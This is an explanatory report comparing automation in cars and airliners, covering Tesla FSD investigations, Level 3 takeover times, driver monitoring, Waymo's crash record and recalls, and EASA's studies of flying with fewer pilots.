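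Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is also SAE Level 2. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect that its cameras were impaired, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA thinks limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

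In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded that investigation, which now covers 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Electrek reported that it was one of three concurrent federal investigations into FSD. Another concerns 58 incidents involving traffic violations, such as running red lights. These included 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

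*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) draws on federal records that list one of the two systems as engaged. This doesn't prove that the system caused a crash, and redactions in the records make it harder for the public to find out whether it did.

Courts and regulators have held both drivers and the manufacturer responsible. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for a dropped phone.

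In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that an automated driving assistance system was on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reported that the driver now faces a manslaughter charge.

A product's name can also affect how much drivers expect of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's marketing was misleading. Tesla dropped the Autopilot name in the state, and the department confirmed the correction in February 2026, according to The Register's *Tesla drops 'Autopilot' branding in California after DMV order* (2026).

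### SAE Level 3 cars, where the driver can look away

The driver of an SAE Level 3 car does not have to monitor the road constantly and can read or watch a film until the car requests a takeover. At that point, the driver may know nothing about the traffic.

In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined results from 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. In 2017, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when there was no urgency, and the slowest took about 26 seconds. A design based on the average would give many of these drivers too little time.

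A driver who has touched the wheel or brake may still not be driving well. In a 2013 experiment, Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse. Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over.

UN rules for SAE Level 3 normally give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts to stop on its own. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 333 metres in ten seconds. Stopping from that speed on a dry road takes roughly another 80 metres.

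| Vehicle | Change in ten seconds | Time or space left |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 60 km/h | 167 metres forward | Depends on the traffic ahead |
| Car at 120 km/h | 333 metres forward | Depends on the traffic ahead |
| Airliner in level cruise at 250 m/s | 2,500 metres forward, no height lost | Usually minutes |
| Airliner 200 feet above the runway, descending at 700 feet per minute | 117 feet down | About seven seconds to touchdown |

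If a stopped lorry comes into view 200 metres ahead of a car travelling at 120 km/h, the car will reach it in six seconds unless it slows down. The car has to brake by itself, because a request giving the driver ten seconds to take over would come too late. Takeover requests work better for events the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway.

A pilot in cruise has far more space than a driver, but not always much more time. On Air France 447, the crew's own inputs took the aircraft from normal flight to a continuous stall warning in 46 seconds. Near the ground, a pilot needs to be following the approach closely before anything goes wrong.

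Carmakers have mostly retreated from SAE Level 3. Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in the United States in late 2023. In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the company had temporarily scrapped it. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes chose a Level 2 system for the updated US S-Class and is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

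S&P Global (2026) reported that BMW was also dropping its system from the updated 7 Series, and that Stellantis had shelved its programme in 2025. BMW's head of research and development said there wasn't enough demand to make the technology profitable. Drive Pilot had a top speed of 95 km/h in Germany and worked only in limited conditions and places.

These were mainly commercial decisions, so they don't show that the takeovers were unsafe. But the low speeds and narrow conditions that make a takeover easier also make the system less useful to buyers.

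### What driver monitoring can and can't detect

The simplest monitoring system measures small turning forces on the steering wheel. Others detect a hand's electrical effect on the rim. Camera systems usually light the driver's face with infrared, then estimate where the head and eyes are pointing and how far the eyelids have closed. If the driver looks away for too long, the car warns them, and some cars eventually slow down and stop.

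In August 2026, Chinese regulators concluded that a hand on the wheel doesn't show where the driver is looking, and Tesla recalled 2.74 million cars built in China to add cabin-camera monitoring to the steering-force check. Hilotin (2026), in *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs*, also described reports of drivers placing plastic doll heads near the mirror to fool the cameras.

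Cameras that monitor drivers have the same weaknesses as a pilot's eye tracker, since glare can spoil the reading and a driver can face the road without paying attention to it. Even if the system measures inattention well, a warning two seconds before a collision doesn't give the driver enough time to respond.

Since July 2026, EU rules have required distraction warnings in all new cars. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds, for example at a phone. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 117 metres in 3.5 seconds, so the warning reduces long distractions but can't prevent every dangerous glance. Separate UN rules require SAE Level 2 systems to check both the driver's eyes and hands, and to give stronger warnings if the driver doesn't respond.

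### Giving the assistant small control tasks

An airline that likes the diversion assistant might let it do a little more each year. It could load the route after the crew chooses an airport, then make the first turn, and later adjust the speed and descent. The crew could gradually end up supervising a machine that conducts the diversion. Even loading the route requires a link to the aircraft's systems, so the assistant would lose the protection of its one-way connection at the first step.

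How long the crew has to supervise a task matters more than how small the action looks.

| New task | How long the crew must watch | If the assistant fails |
|---|---|---|
| Load the chosen route | Seconds, before a pilot activates it | A pilot types it in |
| Make the first turn after the crew agrees | About a minute | A pilot selects the heading |
| Adjust speed and descent until landing | Up to half an hour or more | A pilot takes over, perhaps close to the ground |

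Loading the route is the best candidate for automation because the pilots can compare the loaded route with their choice before it takes effect. The first turn is short and comes when the crew has just been thinking about where to go. Automating continuous control of the descent creates the problem Bainbridge described. If the airline wants to do this, the system needs to detect its own failures without relying on the pilots to notice every error, and keep the aircraft stable while they prepare to take over.

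Handing control back to the pilots needs as much design work as the automated task itself. If two speed sensors disagree, the assistant should remove any guidance that depends on them and display exactly what it has stopped doing. The guidance should return only if a pilot agrees. Before approving a control task for automation, the developer should make the automation fail without warning in a simulator, measure how long crews take to regain a stable flight path, and give the most weight to the slowest crews.

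Pilots also need to practise without the assistant. Real diversions are rare, so most of this practice has to take place in the simulators airline pilots already use regularly. Before introducing the assistant, the airline can test how well crews choose airports and manage a diversion by themselves, then repeat the test every year with new scenarios. If the unaided results get worse, the airline should add practice and wait until they recover before giving the assistant another task.

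## Giving the machine the whole job: driverless cars and aircraft with fewer pilots

A designer can also avoid takeovers by giving the machine the whole job. In an SAE Level 4 taxi, nobody on board has to watch the road, so there is no bored supervisor. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, first tried cars that drove themselves on freeways under human supervision. When it let employees supervise them in 2013, some napped, put on make-up or used their phones. The company dropped that product and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

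### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
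|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The last row is based on three crashes. If the human figure is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, and even the low end is a large improvement. Deaths alone are too rare to compare. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so average drivers would have had only about three deaths over this distance.

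The improvement also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, even those where another driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

The company builds the comparison in four steps:

1. It counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, leaving out parked cars and cars that nothing touched.
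2. It takes human crashes and mileage from police and state records for the same areas, using only passenger vehicles on surface streets.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most.
4. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of them.

The correction for unreported crashes relies on an uncertain estimate, but without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

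Other weaknesses are harder to measure. Waymo chooses where and when it operates, and none of these cities gets much snow. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. It therefore compares Waymo with existing traffic, an easier standard than a sober driver in a new car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined the effect of car age in a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for human-driven vehicles in general and 90% lower than those for the newest ones, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

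The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did a more independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), although it still relied on Waymo for the mileage. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After researchers removed duplicate reports and crashes too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police, 64 crashes remained, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

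Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a person would have reported. If they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes as reportable, the overall reduction would have been 36%.

### Mistakes that don't show up as crashes

Some of Waymo's worst driving has hurt nobody, so it barely affects these figures. Its taxis have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. The company recalled 3,067 cars for a software fix, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said every car had the update, according to The Machine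 Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Construction zones have been a similar problem. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 4,000 taxis in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The recall described more than a dozen cases of taxis driving into closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

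On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of freeway near Burlingame, California, that was closed for ongoing construction. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere else.

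Two more recalls followed within days, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where someone directs traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the total as 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. Waymo was still working on the freeway fix when it filed the recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

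If the software misreads a row of cones, every car in the fleet may make the same mistake until engineers find a fix that works, whereas a human driver who misreads it makes only one mistake. The June recall evidently wasn't enough. An airline that put the same model in every cockpit would have this problem too.

### People who advise the car

Driverless taxis still get help from people. When a Waymo car can't resolve a situation, it sends a question to a remote agent, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path. The agent advises but doesn't steer, and the car keeps the authority to act, which reverses the roles of a pilot and a cockpit assistant. In February 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 agents on duty at a time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars.

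Remote help works only if the cars don't all need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many sent a request for confirmation first. The requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road.

Human advice can also be wrong. According to the NTSB, in January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin sent a human agent a question about whether a school bus ahead had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

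### Other services and the rules they operate under

Other companies publish less data than Waymo. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Baidu's Apollo Go, one of the largest Chinese services, reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai and WeRide also carry passengers in several Chinese cities. According to IIHS, Waymo is the only company in the United States that voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for its competitors. The Chinese companies don't seem to publish enough data for this either.

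The rules for driverless cars are still mostly national or local. The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for driving software, and states decide who may operate. Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021, if a technical supervisor can switch them off remotely. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the government aims to have the full system in force in 2027. China issues many of its permits city by city.

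A UN working group approved a draft international regulation for driverless cars in January 2026. It would require manufacturers to provide a safety case, have a system for managing safety, and monitor the cars once they are on the road.

### Why the taxi record doesn't carry over to airliners

A driverless taxi in trouble can usually stop. Stopping may block traffic, and it can be dangerous on a freeway, but it gives a remote agent time to look at the problem. An airliner in cruise has to keep flying for perhaps twenty minutes or more and then land, whatever has gone wrong with its software.

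Car crashes also happen often enough to give a measurable rate. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the rule used earlier for failure-free testing, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has driven 19 times that distance.

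Airlines had seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, according to IATA, or about one in 5.8 million. To show with 95% confidence that airliners with fewer pilots are at least as safe, they would have to make about 17 million flights without a fatal accident. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each making 1,500 flights a year, would need more than eleven years to do that, or about eighteen years if it had one fatal accident in that time.

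The human standard is also higher in aircraft than in cars. Waymo is measured against the average driver, while an automated airliner would have to match two trained professionals who check each other and already have excellent automation. Accident reports give a one-sided view of those professionals because investigators record the crashes pilots cause, but nobody has a full count of the emergencies they resolve.

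### EASA's study of one pilot in cruise

On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns sleeping. Manufacturers have proposed flying some of these routes with only two pilots, with one flying alone in cruise while the other sleeps. EASA calls this extended minimum-crew operations. It commissioned a group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, to find out whether this arrangement could be as safe as having two pilots at work throughout.

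The group compared the two arrangements in about 25 situations, from routine radio calls to fires. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large pilot survey and two sets of simulator experiments. One set used an Airbus A320 simulator to study sleep and boredom. The other, described in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), tested normal flight and failures in an A350 simulator. The experiments had few participants, and each pilot's period alone was meant to last up to 150 minutes.

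Fatigue was the clearest problem. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews also found it hard to work as a team again after the pilot who had been sleeping came back early.

Crews still handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest as otherwise. However, the returning pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so this didn't test a pilot woken by the emergency.

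In the A350 experiment, the scenario most like the imagined diversion assistant's job was a medical emergency. One pilot, working alone, initially picked the wrong airport. The crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the FOR-DEC routine together. The researchers also concluded that automatically transferring the effects of a failure to the pilot's tablet could reduce workload and errors. An advisory assistant could also do that for two pilots.

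### What the second pilot does

Zon and Roelen identified several jobs that current equipment can't take over from a second pilot, including noticing that a colleague is ill. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice subtle incapacitation. Zon and Roelen found no instrument that detects the whole range of problems as well as a person in the next seat. A camera may miss confusion, and a pilot can go a long time in cruise without touching anything, so inactivity is weak evidence of incapacitation.

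Waking the other pilot only partly solves the problem. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. Pilots in the experiments found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period, and thought it especially unrealistic for a captain to stay out of decisions during an emergency. Some emergencies allow no recovery period. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have about 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask.

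Cross-checking is even harder to replace. Software can check a landing distance but not every decision, and pilots who check their own work may repeat the mistake. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, and a lone pilot might have to stay strapped in for longer.

EASA concluded in June 2025 that, with current cockpits, equal safety with fewer pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is a weaker claim than saying the proposal is dangerous. Manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of the systems they were developing, so the study mostly judged the proposal using equipment that the manufacturers intend to improve.

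### One pilot for the whole flight

A companion report, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), looked at having only one pilot on board from take-off to landing. It cites US accident data from the 1980s. Charter and similar commercial flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Accident records may leave out lone pilots who recovered, and the figures predate systems such as Autoland, but they are strong evidence for a backup of some kind.

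That backup could be another person on board, a ground operator or the aircraft itself. A ground operator assigned to one flight saves no labour. An operator who watches several flights may be bored and then suddenly overloaded. Ground backup also depends on a secure radio link.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck concluded that the aircraft would have to be able to fly autonomously, including choosing an airport and landing. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions when something unexpected happened. Bainbridge warned about this kind of supervisory job, and here the pilot would have no colleague to share it with.

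### How pilots and manufacturers responded

FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association welcomed the result and said the idea had stalled for now. A statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* called the study "not a final verdict" but a reminder not to trade safety for commercial convenience. The associations have an interest in preserving pilots' jobs, and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots. EASA's contractors consulted both sides. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*, notes that EASA kept the project out of public conferences because the subject was so sensitive.

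Manufacturers argue that better systems can make up for having fewer pilots. In an Airbus programme called DragonFly, test pilots simulated sudden incapacitation in an A350 on its way to Lyon. The system took over and diverted to Toulouse, according to FlightGlobal. The test showed that an airliner can divert by itself, but it didn't establish that the system could reliably detect when a diversion was needed.

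The German Aerospace Center has tested a virtual and a remote co-pilot with 14 airline pilots in a simulator, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *German Aerospace Center tests support systems for single- and two-pilot cockpits* (2025).

EASA has kept open the possibility of flying with fewer pilots. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the agency wants a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew and guards against security threats. Manufacturers would first have to prove these systems in normal two-pilot flights.

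The flydubai attack makes the security question harder. The alleged attacker was the co-pilot, but other pilots on board helped to stop the attack, so having only one pilot could remove either an attacker or someone who could stop one. If a lone pilot wanted to crash an aircraft, only the automation or someone on the ground could prevent it, and either would need the authority to override the pilot.

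### Aircraft designed to fly without a pilot

Several companies are starting with smaller aircraft:

| | Aircraft | Who supervises | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Existing aircraft, including military transports | A pilot on board at first | Seeking certification in New Zealand, with the FAA reviewing it in parallel |
| Reliable Robotics | Cessna Caravan, a small cargo aircraft | A pilot on the ground | The FAA accepted its certification plan in 2023 |
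| Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary | New four-seat electric air taxi | People on the ground, each watching several aircraft | Seeking FAA certification; first flight in December 2025 |
| EHang | Two-seat electric air taxi | Staff in a ground control centre | Chinese design approval in 2023, and approval for two operators in 2025 |

None of the three American companies seems to have a fully certified system yet. Reliable Robotics flew a Caravan with nobody on board in 2023, but only for about 12 minutes.

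A ground supervisor can usually change the route or order a landing, which helps in unusual situations. But the radio link can fail, so the aircraft has to be able to continue safely by itself.

An aircraft can be fully automated without a learned model. Wisk and Reliable Robotics rely mainly on conventional, rule-based software for flying, which regulators already know how to assess. Such rules are easier to write for a short air-taxi route with prepared landing sites than for an airliner that might have to divert anywhere in the world.

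### Keep two pilots, keep one, or automate fully

The pilots' associations want two pilots in the cockpit for the whole flight. A count of how much the second pilot adds should change their minds. Airlines could run an automated checker silently on ordinary flights and record which dangerous errors it caught and which only the second pilot caught. If the second pilot caught nothing that the checker missed in 17 million flights, the rate of errors that only a person catches would probably be below today's fatal accident rate. Airlines make that many flights in about five months, although they would first have to install the checker across their fleets. EASA's plan to prove new systems with two pilots on board would allow such a test without putting passengers at extra risk.

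Supporters of one pilot with an assistant can point out that pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, although the sleeping pilot is within arm's reach. The case for a single pilot would be much weaker if lone pilots with the best available assistant still chose unsuitable airports more often than unaided pairs did. If pairs chose unsuitable airports 5% of the time and assisted lone pilots 15%, a trial with about 140 simulated flights in each group would probably detect the difference. Supporters should also reconsider if a monitor can't detect incapacitation within 90 seconds, as a colleague can, without frequent false alarms.

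The case for full automation is that sharing control between a person and a machine may be the worst arrangement to settle on. If an aircraft must be able to land itself whenever its only pilot passes out, the developer has already done most of the work of removing the pilot. The pilot who stays has little to do until something unusual happens. Waymo's experience supports skipping shared control, but its use of remote agents shows that people are still useful in unusual situations even when nobody is driving.

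Supporters of full automation should change their minds if ground supervisors keep having to rescue aircraft from situations the software can't handle, or if pilotless aircraft crash more often than piloted ones on the same kind of work. Small cargo aircraft could provide that evidence sooner than airliners. If piloted ones had a fatal accident every 300,000 flight hours, a pilotless fleet would need to fly about 900,000 hours without a crash that would have killed anyone on board to show that it was no worse. That would take 100 aircraft nine years if each flew 1,000 hours a year.
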